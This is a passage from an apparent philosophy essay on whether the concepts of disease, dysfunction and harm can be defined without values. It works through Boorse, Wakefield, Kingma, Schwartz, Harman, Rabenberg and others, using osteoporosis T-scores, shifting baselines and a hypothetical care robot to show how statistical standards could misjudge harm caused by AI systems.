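In 2010 Kingma raised a different problem, about situations instead of groups. Thorell explains it with Kingma's example of a woman called Carol. When Carol rests after a meal, her gut works at full capacity. When she fasts or exercises, it is almost dormant, and this is healthy. So a theory of normal function has to take account of what is typical in a given situation. But if Carol swallows a poison that paralyses her gut, it is almost dormant again, which is typical of people who have swallowed that poison. The poisoned gut therefore counts as healthy if the theory takes the situation into account, but if the theory leaves the situation out, it can't explain why the fasting gut is healthy.

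This would be dangerous in a care robot, because many injuries are typical responses to something. Thorell mentions elsewhere that liver failure is typical after a paracetamol overdose and fractures are typical after violence. A broken hip might then count as normal for a man who has just fallen downstairs.

Hausman answered that acquiring an incapacity may be normal in some situation even if the incapacity itself is not. Thorell makes this precise with a table for each organ, listing how it would perform in every possible situation. In a healthy gut's table, the gut is active after a meal and dormant during a fast, while in the poisoned gut's table it is dormant in both. If we gave the standard organism for Carol's reference class a gut with the second table, the organism's life expectancy would fall. Carol's gut is therefore less efficient than it should be, even if its reaction to the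 poison was typical.

Kingma objected in 2016 that this approach would classify a healthy pregnancy as a collection of pathologies. Pregnant women are less able to run and bend than other women, their immune systems are partly suppressed and their bladders hold less. Thorell replies that the foetus and the hormones are part of the situation. Other women would have the same difficulties if they were pregnant, so both groups have the same tables.

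That seems right about pregnancy, but why isn't the poison part of the situation too? Any gut would stop with that poison in it. Thorell has to answer that the poison has changed the table itself, which is convincing if the damage is lasting but less so if the poison soon wears off. Opioid painkillers, for example, slow digestion. The robot could describe its patient's sluggish gut as a healthy organ in an unusual situation, or as one that has temporarily stopped working properly. So the reply works for lasting damage, but temporary effects require a further rule for separating the organ from its situation. That rule might be entirely factual, so the dilemma is weaker evidence that values are involved than the argument about reference classes is.

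### What doctors do with bones

Boorse has also dismissed the worry about rival reference classes, saying that medicine already has a concept of health and that alternatives to it "exist only in the minds of philosophers". In *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, Binney (2022) checked this claim against the medical literature and found doctors using reference classes that Boorse's theory forbids.

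Doctors diagnose osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones, with a scan that measures bone density. They convert the reading into a T-score:

$$T = \frac{b - \bar{b}}{\sigma}$$

Here $b$ is the patient's bone density, and $\bar{b}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation among young adults. Since 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) has defined osteoporosis as a score of −2.5 or lower. Its 2007 standard for postmenopausal women and men aged 50 and over uses data from white American women aged 20 to 29. If the man with the mending hip has his bones scanned, his doctors will compare them with the bones of women in their twenties, whereas Boorse would compare him with men of about eighty.

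The doctors' purpose is to predict fractures. Bones usually lose density with age, so a comparison with other old people would hide a risk that most of them share. The use of women as the standard for men has a different explanation. Men have larger bones and therefore higher average readings, but a man and a woman with the same reading have about the same risk of fracture. If doctors compared men with men, a man would qualify for the diagnosis at a lower risk than a woman. Many clinicians find this unreasonable, and Binney describes their view as an ethical intuition that people at equal risk should receive the same diagnosis. (Doctors have a more mundane reason for using some reference group: scanners from different manufacturers give different readings, and T-scores make them comparable.)

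The WHO even considered basing the cutoff on people who were already ill, by setting it two standard deviations above the mean bone density of patients with fractures. It did not adopt this method, because the bone densities of people who will have fractures overlap heavily with those of people who won't. Binney finds no sign that anyone objected to it for using the wrong kind of reference class.

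Many doctors now use a calculator called FRAX, which combines bone density with age, smoking, earlier fractures and other factors to estimate a patient's risk of fracture over ten years. Binney describes several rules for when that risk is high enough to justify treatment:

| Rule | Risk at which treatment starts |
|---|---|
| United States, National Osteoporosis Foundation | 20% at any age |
| United Kingdom, earlier guidance | Rises with age, from 7% at fifty to 34% at ninety |
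| United Kingdom, later guidance | Rises with age until seventy, then stays at 20% |
| Lebanon, proposed model | 10% until seventy, then rises with age |

A woman of ninety with a 25 per cent risk would have been below the earlier British threshold and above the later one, without any change in her bones. The thresholds differ partly because of the cost of treatment and the number of people doctors would treat unnecessarily.

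Boorse concedes that osteoporosis is a problem for his theory. He suggests that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, so young adults might be the right standard for everyone. But that standard would make menopause pathological, which he admits medicine is not ready to accept, and it wouldn't explain why doctors compare men with women. He also says that clinicians confuse diseases with risk factors. He may be right, since a treatment threshold doesn't obviously separate health from disease. But he has defended his reference classes by appealing to medical usage, so it is awkward for him to dismiss that usage when it conflicts with his theory.

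Binney (2024) notes in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* that physicians compare a child's bones with those of other children of the same age and sex, but may also adjust for puberty, body size, muscle mass and "bone age", which measures how mature the skeleton is. Binney argues that they calibrate these adjustments using what they already know about health and disease. Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl has not started puberty and has thin bones for her age. If she is just a late developer, it makes sense to compare her with girls at the same stage, and her bones may turn out normal. But if an illness has delayed her puberty, the same comparison will hide some of the damage. So her doctor has to judge whether the delay is healthy before choosing the comparison group.

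The choice of comparison group affects which children doctors identify as having little bone. *Impact of outer width of the metacarpal diaphysis* examined hand X-rays of eight-year-olds to find those with the least bone. When the researchers compared each child with all others of the same sex, most of those they identified had narrow bones. When they compared each child only with others whose bones were similarly wide, the group they identified had a more even spread of bone widths.

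The evidence from children shows that doctors rely on a prior view of who is healthy, but that view may be factual. For instance, they may know that late developers usually catch up. The evidence from adults counts more strongly against the claim that the comparison group can be chosen without values, because fairness and cost influenced which people doctors compared.

### How low is too low?

Even if everyone agrees on the reference class, someone still has to say how far below typical a part must fall before it is dysfunctional. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, calls this the line-drawing problem. His example is Mr Smith, a man of seventy whose heart once had an ejection fraction (a measure of how much blood it pumps out with each beat) of about 50 per cent, which was below the average of 60 but still normal. It has now dropped to 20 per cent, fluid is leaking into his lungs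 and he is short of breath. His heart became dysfunctional somewhere between 50 and 20, but it is not clear what determines where the line falls.

Wakefield answers that natural selection favoured a certain range of functioning, and that anything outside that range is dysfunctional. Schwartz objects that selection only ranks the alternatives. Suppose a trait has five inherited variants, whose bearers can expect to have 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours each variant over the ones below it, but this ranking doesn't establish where normal variation ends. A printer's manufacturer can specify an acceptable number of pages per minute, but hearts have no manufacturer to set such a standard. Also, Mr Smith did not inherit his heart failure, so selection for or against inherited variants doesn't apply to it directly.

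Boorse leaves the cutoff to convention and can reply that it is merely vague. Amoretti and Lalumera compare his position to setting an income limit for a tax exemption. Somebody earning 40,000 euros may miss out while somebody earning 39,999 does not, but that doesn't make income a matter of opinion.

The cutoff also has to vary from group to group. If it always marked off the lowest 5 per cent, then 5 per cent of twenty-year-old women would have diseased hearts, though heart failure is very rare at that age, and many cases would be missed in groups where a disease is common. We need a reason for moving the cutoff, and Schwartz proposes to look at consequences: functioning is too low when it significantly reduces the ability to carry out some activity that has long been standard in the species. This gives the right answer about Mr Smith, who can't breathe properly. But Amoretti and Lalumera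 report that Kingma doubts we can say which activities are "standard" without making value judgements. "Significantly" looks hard to define neutrally too. Amoretti and Lalumera also report Rachel Cooper's observation that doctors moved the cutoff for high blood pressure as trials showed at what level treatment was beneficial.

Whether a conventional line is harmless depends on what people use it for. It hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everybody does the same. Boorse's cutoff for normal functioning is much like this while it only settles how pathologists use a word, but once a machine acts on it, some places for the cutoff are better than others.

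If some function follows a bell curve among an AI system's 100 million users, a cutoff 1.64 standard deviations below the mean would class about 5 million of them as dysfunctional, and a cutoff 2.5 below would class about 620,000. The choice of cutoff would therefore decide whether more than 4 million people get a warning or an unwanted call to their doctor. The first cutoff produces more false alarms and the second misses more people who need help, so the designer has to decide how bad each mistake is. The WHO faced this choice with osteoporosis. According to Binney, it chose −2.5 as a compromise between capturing as many future fractures as possible and not including too many people who would never have one.

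The errors also add up when a machine monitors several functions. If it checks twenty, each with a 5 per cent cutoff, and the functions are independent of one another, the chance that an ordinary person falls below at least one line is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Real organs are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a robot that raised an alarm at every shortfall could raise one for most of its patients.

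A sharp cutoff also gives strange results about individual losses. With the kidney example's cutoff of 45, a drug that reduced a man's filtration rate from 100 to 46 would leave him normal, while one that reduced it from 46 to 44 would make him diseased. A machine that counted only crossings of the cutoff would choose the first drug. Hausman's comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a cutoff. But the designer then has to say how large a loss must be to matter, or even the small loss of function from a glass of whisky may count as an injury.

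### Choosing a standard and applying it

Even if values help to set the comparison group and the cutoff, the definition of disease can still be factual. Kingma has since distinguished four places where values might enter: everyday and practical talk about illness, the definition of disease, the method of making that definition measurable, and the justification for that method. Amoretti and Lalumera use her distinctions to separate two kinds of normativism. Strong normativists put an evaluative term such as "harm" or "suffering" into the definition itself. Weak normativists accept a factual definition but think that values help to determine the reference class or the cutoff. Amoretti and Lalumera prefer to call the weak view "value-conscious naturalism", because many scientific concepts are in the same position, including the WHO's "underlying cause of death".

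Thorell (2023) defends a similar naturalist position in *Health and Disease* and doesn't claim that anyone can justify its measurements without values. This is a considerable concession, because Thorell had already worked out a detailed naturalistic theory. The position also fits the evidence from osteoporosis better than Boorse's does.

The distinction preserves part of the neutrality claim. People with different values must reach the same verdict once they have agreed on the reference class and the margin. One doctor may think that old people take too many drugs and another that they take too few, but if both use men aged 75 to 84 as the reference class and 1.64 standard deviations as the margin, they have to agree that the man with the mending hip has normal kidneys. They can still disagree about whether to use that class and that margin, and facts about his kidneys can't settle that disagreement.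 The claim that facts alone fix the target is therefore too strong.

With an AI system, a few developers may choose the settings for everyone. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* applies the reference-class problem to software design, where a developer may have to decide when snoring counts as unhealthy. It recommends that developers document how such concepts drive their decisions, which would at least let the two doctors see what they disagree about.

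Using values to set a medical cutoff would not make it fit every patient. Amoretti and Lalumera point out that these values usually concern populations. A blood pressure of 140 over 90 may count as a disease because treatment is cheap and benefits enough people, even if a person with that reading feels well.

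## What if impairment is common, or AI changes what is typical?

Even after the care robot's designers have settled on a comparison group and a cutoff, they still have a problem if most people in the group are unwell. Most people have fatty streaks in their arteries by the age of twenty, according to a medical overview that Boorse quotes. These streaks are the earliest sign of atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits, and Boorse thinks perhaps nearly all adults have the disease in the arteries of the heart. If "normal" just meant "usual", these diseased arteries would count as normal.

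Boorse rejected the idea that healthy means common in 1975, two years before he published his full theory. He pointed out that tooth decay is common but still a disease, while unusual strength is rare but not unhealthy. His theory easily explains why strength is not a disease, because it counts only a shortfall in function as disease. Tooth decay is harder to explain, because what counts as a shortfall still depends on what is typical.

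### Boorse's answers

Boorse's first answer is that every part of the body, including each tooth, must work in its typical way. If people had four decayed teeth on average, scattered evenly over twenty-eight, any particular tooth would be sound in six people out of seven. Each cavity would then be a departure from what is typical for that tooth, even if almost everybody had at least one.

This doesn't work for damage spread evenly, such as lungs irritated by polluted air or arteries that thicken with age. Boorse added his clause about environmentally caused limits on function to cover the lungs. He accepted that, even with this clause, a genetic condition everyone had could not count as a disease, and that internal decline typical of old age would count as normal.

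A disease need not be universal to be a problem for a definition based on typical functioning. Schwartz cites estimates that more than 30 per cent of dogs in some breeds have seriously defective hip joints, that over 17 per cent of men above seventy have serious urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate, and that 16 per cent of people over eighty-five have dementia of the Alzheimer's type. The environmental clause doesn't help, since none of these has a clear environmental cause. If only the lowest 5 per cent of people over eighty-five counted as abnormal, about two-thirds of those with dementia would count as normal.

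Schwartz makes the point with two imaginary areas of the brain that both lose cells with age. Among men of seventy, the lowest 30 per cent in one area have symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but only the lowest 2 per cent in the other do. Doctors would surely set a different cutoff for disease in each area, but a rule based on frequency alone gives them no reason to. Hausman's reading of Boorse, which measures how far a part falls short of the median, handles these cases better. But it stops working once more than half the group is ill, because the median person is then ill too.

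The philosopher Karen Neander gave an extreme version of this objection. If a disease spreads until a body part no longer does its job in most people, a statistical theory implies that the job is no longer its function, so nobody is diseased any more. She called this "nonsense". Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* adds that such cases are not just science fiction, citing ultraviolet damage in frogs and toads.

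Boorse replied in 2002 that "typical" never meant typical at this moment. The relevant period includes the present but reaches far into the past, for longer than "a lifetime or two" and perhaps for millennia. If everyone's heart failed tomorrow, the hearts would still be diseased by the standard of the last thousand years. Garson thinks this costs Boorse one of his main arguments, which was that functions don't depend on history. A lion that popped into existence from nowhere would have no past, so on Boorse's theory its heart would have no function. Designers of care robots can live with that. They have more reason to worry about how long the period should be, since Boorse gives only a rough idea. (Boorse's is not the only statistical theory on offer. Kraemer developed another in 2013 specifically to deal with epidemic and universal disease.)

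### How a baseline drifts

The length of the period matters a great deal when a whole population declines. In an invented example, people score 100 on average on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 15, so a cutoff 1.64 standard deviations below the mean is 75.4. Everyone then comes to rely on an AI assistant and loses three points a year for ten years.

| Year | Mean score | Cutoff based on the current mean | Share below the current cutoff | Share below the original cutoff |
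|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75.4 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 85 | 60.4 | 5% | 26% |
| 10 | 70 | 45.4 | 5% | 64% |

By the original standard, almost two-thirds of the population has a memory dysfunction after ten years. By the current one, nothing has happened. The reason is simple algebra. If $x$ is a person's original score, $m$ the original mean, $d$ the margin and $L$ the loss that everyone shares, then

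$$x - L < (m - L) - d \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x < m - d$$

The loss cancels out, so a shared loss of sixty points would be as invisible as one of three.

Real losses would be less even. Suppose half the population uses the assistant and drops to an average of 70, while the other half stays at 100. The overall mean is now 85. If the margin stays at 24.6 points, 26 per cent of the users fall below the cutoff. But if the designers also recalculate the standard deviation, it rises to about 21 because of the gap between the two halves. The cutoff then drops to about 50, and only 9 per cent of the users fall below it. So a routine update of the statistics could hide most of the damage even when half the population is unharmed.

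Boorse's long period slows the drift. If scores fell suddenly from 100 to 70 and stayed there, a baseline averaged over the last $W$ years would, after $t$ of those years, be

$$B(t) = 100 - 30\,\frac{t}{W}$$

After fifty years, a thousand-year baseline would have fallen only to 98.5. A hundred-year baseline would be at 85, and a twenty-year baseline would have reached 70 long before. The formula gives every year equal weight. The baseline would fall faster if every person had equal weight instead, because far more people are alive now than in most earlier centuries.

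However, there are no memory test results for most of the last thousand years, so the thousand-year baseline would have to be an informed guess. It would also offer little protection to abilities that became common recently. Most people could not read for most of the last thousand years. If AI systems that read everything aloud left the whole world illiterate, this would not count as a loss against a long enough baseline, though it would against one based on the last fifty years. A designer who wants to protect both memory and reading may need a different period for each, and the statistics don't determine which abilities should get the shorter one.

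The cutoff can also drift upward. If good AI tutors raised the mean from 100 to 130, the cutoff would rise to 105.4, and a woman who still scored 100 would become dysfunctional without any change in her memory. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, one that happens to somebody only because something else has changed, as when a man becomes an uncle. In 2014 Boorse listed improvements in population health and Cambridge changes among his critics' newer objections, but he didn't change his theory in response to either.

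An AI system that many people use can change the standard by which its designers judge it. If they score it by the share of users who fall below a cutoff, and keep updating that cutoff from users' data, the system could make every user worse at the same rate without affecting its score, even if nobody intended this. Designers can avoid this by fixing the baseline before the system is released, but they then have to pick a date, and a baseline from before smartphones might set a different standard for memory than a later one. It would also help to keep measuring people who don't use the system, for as long as there are any, because without them it would be hard to tell whether the system caused a decline.

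### A norm fixed by evolution

A theorist who defines functions by natural selection can answer Neander's objection more briefly. However common tooth decay is today, it cannot change what selection preserved teeth for. Selection can stop maintaining a trait, but this takes many generations, so a software company is unlikely to change a trait's function in the time between product releases.

The selected-effects account identifies what memory is for, but not how well it must work to count as normal. If everybody's memory stopped working altogether, the selected-effects theorist could say at once that something had gone wrong. A fall from 100 to 70 is harder to classify, because of Schwartz's line-drawing problem. The imaginary population in the table could lose a good deal of its memory before the loss definitely counted as dysfunction by this standard.

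A standard based on what natural selection preserved can also fit modern life badly. Wakefield discusses a gene called C-III that helps the body produce triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Some people carry one copy of a mutation that disables the gene, which lowers their triglycerides and therefore their risk of heart disease. Wakefield treats the mutation as a harmless dysfunction, because the gene no longer does what selection preserved it for. Boorse replies that if the gene has become harmful in every environment people now live in, it no longer has a function, like the eyes of fish that live in dark caves. He notes that the case is complicated by the fact that two copies of the mutation are harmful everywhere. On Wakefield's view, a drug that imitated a single copy would cause a dysfunction, so an AI system told to prevent dysfunction would have to count the drug as harmful even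 if it prevented heart attacks.

In a similar example, Hausman says that a person with a mildly overactive thyroid may be healthier overall than someone with a normal one if they live among too many fast-food restaurants. He also allows that some standards of efficiency have changed as people have taken up new activities. That makes his theory fit modern life better, but it permits some of the drift in standards that an evolutionary norm was supposed to prevent.

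Griffiths and Matthewson acknowledge that dysfunction is only one way life can go badly for an organism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their scheme, an organism may also work properly but be in the wrong environment, or in one that is normal for it but inhospitable, or it may have developed in response to misleading signs of the conditions it would face. An AI system could put its users in the wrong environment without damaging any part of them. If an app keeps a man up until three every night by feeding his curiosity, his curiosity may be doing what it evolved to do. Under a standard based only on dysfunction, this would not count as harm until the lost sleep damaged something.

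### Are lost skills lost functions?

The example so far has assumed that the standard covers a worse memory, but it doesn't cover many of the abilities that people might lose to AI. Suppose a doctor does colonoscopies for a year with software that marks suspicious growths, and afterwards finds fewer growths than she used to when the software is off. Her hospital would have good reason to worry. But on Boorse's theory a function has to be typical of her age and sex, and women her age don't typically have this skill. Natural selection didn't preserve the skill either, so if her eyes and brain work as well as before, she has no dysfunction.

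Her patients might, if she misses a growth and it becomes a cancer. The standard will count the cancer, perhaps years later, but not the loss of skill that led to it, so an AI system that relied on the standard would notice the problem only when it was too late to help. This seems to me a serious gap in a standard for avoiding harm, though it is not an objection to Boorse, who never meant his theory to cover professional competence.

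Memory, learning and reasoning are better candidates, because people everywhere have long depended on them. But even here, poor performance doesn't always mean dysfunction. A student who lets a chatbot write her essay may not recall a sentence of it the next day. Her memory may have become worse at storing things, or it may work normally but have had nothing to store, because she never thought about the essay. Boorse's definition concerns readiness to perform a function, so only the weakened memory would be a dysfunction. Kraemer likewise allows a trait to keep its function through generations that never need it, provided that the trait would typically have performed the function if needed.

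A test of what people remember from work they did with AI therefore can't settle whether AI has damaged their memories. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to use AI or not, since those who choose to rely on it may have differed from the start. They would then take the AI away, give both groups the same new material to learn, and make sure both paid attention to it. They would also need to test everyone again after some weeks of practice to see whether any loss was permanent.

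Suppose such an experiment found a real decline caused by lack of practice. Boorse says that failing to develop one's capacities fully is not in general a disease, which suggests that being out of practice is not one either. But his definition sets a minimum level of functioning, regardless of how someone came to be below it. As with the kidney drugs, a loss of any size counts as disease only if it takes the person below that level.

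### Abilities above normal

The problem is worse for people who start far above the cutoff. A drug or an operation might lower a woman's score on the imaginary memory test from 160 to 100. She could no longer do the work she loves, but her memory would be exactly typical. Under a standard that counts only falls below normal, nobody would have harmed her.

Whether a loss of ability counts as harm can depend on how it happened. Boorse describes a strong man who develops Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little hormone, and can then lift no more than an ordinary man. He is diseased because his glands work less well than normal, even though his strength is ordinary. If he had reached the same level by giving up training, he would be healthy. Under this definition, a robot would harm him if it damaged his glands, but not if it made his muscles average and left every part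 of him working at a typical level.

Boorse's environmental clause might cover the woman with the remarkable memory. It counts as disease any "limitation on functional ability caused by environmental agents", and doesn't require the result to be below average, so the loss could qualify if a drug took sixty points from her. But Schwartz reports that Boorse later discussed dropping the clause. A developer who relied on it would also have to explain which outside influences count, since schools, diets and chatbots all affect what people can do.

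Another way to protect her is to count every gain in function as a gain in health, even if human beings don't normally have that function. Boorse considers this view, on which the Bionic Woman, a television heroine with artificial limbs and an artificial ear, would be healthier than the rest of us, and removing her implants would make her less healthy. He rejects it as an account of ordinary health. He argues that all treatment below the norm has the same goal, but improvements above it can conflict. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows, and choosing between them takes a judgement about what is worth doing in life.

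That is a good reason not to tell an AI system to make people as healthy as possible in this sense, but a weaker reason to let it take away abilities people already have. A rule against making the sprinter slower doesn't require anyone to decide whether sprinting is better than weightlifting, unless protecting one ability means giving up another. But such a rule compares the sprinter with how she was before, so it no longer depends on what is normal for human beings.

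## Is every dysfunction a harm, and every harm a dysfunction?

A drug that slowed a champion sprinter to an ordinary pace would seem to harm her, even if every part of her body still worked at a typical level. If so, some harms are not dysfunctions. Some dysfunctions also seem to harm nobody. Either kind of case would count against the harm claim, which identifies harm with being pushed below normal functioning.

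### Dysfunctions that do no harm

The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt objected that Boorse's theory makes everybody ill, because we all have some dying or malfunctioning cells and, on the theory, one such cell is enough for disease. Boorse accepted most of this, denying only that it makes us all ill. He replied that nobody is completely normal to a pathologist, and that one dead cell is a trivial bit of pathology, except in tissues that constantly die and regrow.

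Boorse has since collected less trivial examples. About one person in ten has a fungal infection of the foot, and many of them don't know it. Autopsies suggest that perhaps half the population has emphysema, which destroys the walls of the air spaces in the lungs, but only 18 people in 1,000 have ever been told by a health professional that they have it. Symptoms don't appear until at least a third of the functioning lung tissue has stopped working. The World Health Organization lists warts in its classification of diseases, but one dermatology handbook advises doctors to tell their patients that warts are harmless.

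Wakefield thinks that a condition has to be harmful to be a disorder, so he excludes harmless ones. Someone who has donated a kidney lacks an organ that evolution provided, but the studies Wakefield cites found no effect on donors' lifespan, reproductive success or overall kidney function. Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, carried typhoid bacteria in her gallbladder without any symptoms. Most people infected with tuberculosis never develop the active disease, because their immune systems contain it. Wakefield also cites a cherry angioma on his own abdomen, a red dot made of a few misdirected capillaries, and says that nobody would seriously consider it a disorder.

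Boorse answers from medical textbooks. Early kidney disease also leaves overall kidney function normal until about half of the filtering units are gone, but doctors still call it a disease. So normal overall function doesn't prove that a missing kidney isn't a disorder. Latent tuberculosis leaves a lesion in the lung. Mallon's death certificate listed 24 years of being a carrier as a contributory cause of death, so being a carrier may have harmed her. The World Health Organization lists the red dot under diseases. Wakefield tries to separate disease in a part from disease of the whole person, but Boorse finds no such distinction in medicine, where a person with a diseased pancreas has pancreatic disease.

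Boorse's account seems to capture how doctors use the word "disorder" better than Wakefield's, and Wakefield has made some concessions. In comments on the University at Buffalo's *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* (2020), the philosopher Neil Feit observes that Wakefield now accepts mild harm as sufficient and counts a dysfunction as a disorder if it typically causes harm, even if it never harms the particular patient. Feit points out that many supposedly harmless dysfunctions then become disorders, which weakens Wakefield's original reason for adding a harm condition.

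Boorse and Wakefield agree that some dysfunctions are harmless, which matters more to a designer of AI systems than their disagreement about what to call them. Boorse thinks that warts are harmless diseases, and Wakefield thinks that a missing kidney is a harmless dysfunction but not a disease.

Boorse also has a good reason to leave harm out, since including it would require him to say by whose standards a condition is harmful. Wakefield relies on social values, and he uses them to defend the reasoning behind American psychiatry's decision in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. He argues that even if homosexuality did involve a dysfunction, changing values could lead people to see it as harmless. So a designer who wants a value-free list has to take Boorse's, which includes harmless conditions such as warts and dead cells. To pick out the harmful ones, she still needs the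 standard of harm that the list was supposed to provide.

Boorse mentions a purely factual filter, which would count only dysfunctions that show up in an organism's "gross output", the performance of the whole body as opposed to its cells and tissues. He offers it to Wakefield as a way to define a narrower term than "disease", not as a test for harm. It would exclude the dead cell, but also the early stages of serious diseases. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks insulin-producing cells for years, and the classic signs appear only after more than 90 per cent of them are gone. If a contaminated drug destroyed 85 per cent of a patient's insulin-producing cells, a robot with this filter might well conclude that the drug had done him no harm.

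### Harms that leave every part working

Suppose a flaw in the care robot's software lets a thief empty the savings account of the man with the mending hip. His heart, lungs and memory work as well as they did the day before. The theft may damage his health later, if he can no longer afford heating, but the thief has already harmed him. Shiffrin thinks that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm, and Rabenberg thinks she suffers a slight one, but hardly anyone would say either of a pensioner who loses his life savings.

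Some cases are less clear. *The harm of medical disorder as harm in the damage sense* (Limbaugh, 2019) describes a case in which a friend bakes Limbaugh some cookies as a surprise, but the man who is supposed to deliver them eats them. Limbaugh never hears about the cookies, so he isn't disappointed. He finds it plausible that the theft harmed him anyway, but concedes that somebody could reasonably deny it. Someone who denies it might say that the thief wronged Limbaugh without harming him.

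That answer is less convincing if the robot locks its patient in his flat for a month with good food and an exercise bike, since he might come out fitter than he went in. Or suppose the robot tells him, falsely, that his daughter has died. He grieves, as almost anyone would, and the lie hurts him because his memory, his attachment to her and his capacity for grief are all working normally.

People also choose to lose functions. Many contraceptive pills work by preventing ovulation, which is clearly a normal function of the ovaries. Boorse says that all surgery produces pathology, "if only a tiny scar", and that it is silly to think justified treatment can't. There is nothing wrong with this as biology, but a robot that equated dysfunction with harm would have to count each contraceptive pill a woman takes as a small harm to her.

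The woman takes the pill in order not to ovulate, so she wants the loss of function itself. The robot's designer might compare the pill to a surgeon's incision, an injury outweighed by its benefits, but the surgeon would gladly avoid the incision if she could reach the hip some other way.

If the robot secretly crushed the same pills into the food of a woman who was trying to conceive, her ovaries would respond in the same way, but the robot would have seriously harmed her. Limbaugh makes a similar point about kidneys. Whether having only one is a disorder does not depend on whether a surgeon removed the other with the patient's permission or organ thieves stole it. Because the physical result can be identical, a robot that measures only how well organs work can't distinguish donation from theft.

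### Worse off than what?

Philosophers mostly define harm without referring to how organs function. On comparative accounts, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before, or than she would have been without it. On non-comparative accounts, an event harms her if it puts her in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. In a 2026 survey of the concept, Zhou still finds significant disagreements about what counts as harm.

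Harman's *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009) gives the non-comparative account closest to the harm claim. Harman holds that you harm someone if you cause her "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". To explain what makes such a state bad, she adds that a person in it falls short, in at least one respect, of "the normal healthy state" for the species. This leading theory of harm therefore uses normal health as its baseline, but Harman offers it only as a sufficient condition for harm.

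Harman wants such a baseline because of a puzzle about people who don't exist yet. Suppose a government adopts a lax policy on nuclear waste. The policy changes who works where and who meets whom, and so which children are born. Centuries later, leaking waste gives some of their descendants cancer. These descendants are not worse off than they would have been under a stricter policy, because they would never have existed under it. If their lives are worth living, comparative accounts have trouble explaining how the policy harmed them. Harman can explain it easily, since cancer is worse than normal health whatever the alternative was.

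Other cases are harder for Harman. The table applies three baselines to cases that Rabenberg discusses, one of which originally came from the philosopher Matthew Hanser. The last column treats her condition as if it were a complete definition.

| Case | Worse off than before? | Worse off than without the event? | Below the normal healthy state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim breaks a man's arm. If he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment | Yes | No | Yes |
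| Bob's cold would have ended today, but someone warms the room and it lasts another day | No | Yes | Yes |
| A brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence | Yes | Yes | Not in intelligence |
| A billionaire loses a thousand dollars | Yes | Yes | No |
| A wizard gives someone with a missing arm a new one, which often hurts | No | No | Yes |

Rabenberg finds harm in every case except the wizard's, and no column matches his verdicts in every case. Limbaugh describes a medical version of the case of Jim and Joe. In atrial fibrillation, part of the heart beats irregularly, and blood pools there and can form clots. Once clots have formed, the weak heartbeat may be all that keeps them from reaching the lungs, where they would do more damage. In that case, the patient is better off with the fibrillation than without it. So if harm means being worse off than one would otherwise be, the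 fibrillation stops being harmful when it becomes more dangerous.

Harman's partial answer to the wizard case is that a doctor who improves a patient's condition without curing it prevents a worse state but does not cause the bad state that remains. Rabenberg accepts this for some treatments. But the wizard made the new arm, including its aches, so Harman seems committed to saying that he harmed the person he helped.

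Harman accepts that surgeons harm their patients. Surgery is permissible because it prevents greater harm, and she thinks this explains why it is a last resort. So a robot in an operating theatre should treat an incision as a harm, which gives it a reason to keep the cut small.

A more serious difficulty is that Harman counts the hardships of slavery as harms. Some of these are pain and illness, but a slave in perfect health is still not free to leave. Her account seems to need a wider range of bad states than "normal healthy state" suggests.

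One could combine the baselines. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* holds that someone suffers harm if and only if she is badly off or worse off than before. This gives the answers Rabenberg wants about the broken arm, the cold, the genius and the billionaire, though it still counts the person with the aching arm as harmed. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have objected that the theory misclassifies temporary benefits and can't explain why death is a harm. Unruh has defended it against both objections.

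Rabenberg gives healthy functioning a smaller role. Suppose Bob is healthy and has taken a pill that will turn him into a bodybuilder unless the room gets warmer. Somebody turns up the heating and the pill fails. Bob has missed a bigger improvement in his health than when his cold lasted an extra day, but Rabenberg doesn't think the heating harmed him this time. He argues that preventing an improvement harms a person only if it leaves him badly off in the same respect. On this view, a robot that intercepted a sick man's antibiotics would harm him, while one that intercepted a healthy man's muscle-building drug would not, though it might well wrong him.

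This is a sensible use for a healthy baseline, because it separates harming people from failing to make them better than well. It requires someone to decide where being badly off begins, which raises the usual difficulties of setting a cutoff. It also applies only to missed improvements. Rabenberg thinks that every actual decline in a component of a person's well-being is a harm, however well off the person remains, so the sprinter's loss of speed counts as a harm without any cutoff.

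### Lost goods and hidden damage

Hanser defines harm by what happens to a person, not by whether they are in a bad state. On his account, a person suffers harm when they lose some amount of a "basic good", such as sight or intelligence, or are prevented from gaining one. The genius counts as harmed because she has lost intelligence, even though most people never had as much as she did.

The prevention half of this definition is too broad. Rabenberg imagines a dying patient with a paralysed little finger. One pill would leave her paraplegic but able to wiggle the finger easily. Another would cure her completely, except that wiggling the finger would always hurt slightly. If a doctor gives her the second pill at her request, he prevents her from getting a painless finger, and Hanser has to count that as a harm.

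Death is also a difficult case for Hanser's account. He wants to say that the dead have lost their vital powers, but Rabenberg answers that you can lose something only if you go on existing without it. Lee, in *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming*, objects that an event counts as suffering a harm only because it leaves someone in a harmed state. If so, the explanation of harm still depends on states.

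Hanser's list of goods also depends on a view about what makes a life good. He describes basic goods as those that make possible "a wide variety of the potential components of a reasonably happy life". Almost anybody would include sight, but people who disagree about happiness may disagree about whether to include fertility or physical strength.

Limbaugh tries to improve on Wakefield's harm condition by drawing on how people ordinarily talk about poison. We call a bottle of poison harmful even on the shelf, because of what it would do if somebody drank it. Limbaugh argues that a dysfunction can likewise damage people without hurting them yet. Someone with severe depression still has a disorder during a dreamless sleep, and so does a diabetic who loves the diet that keeps her healthy.

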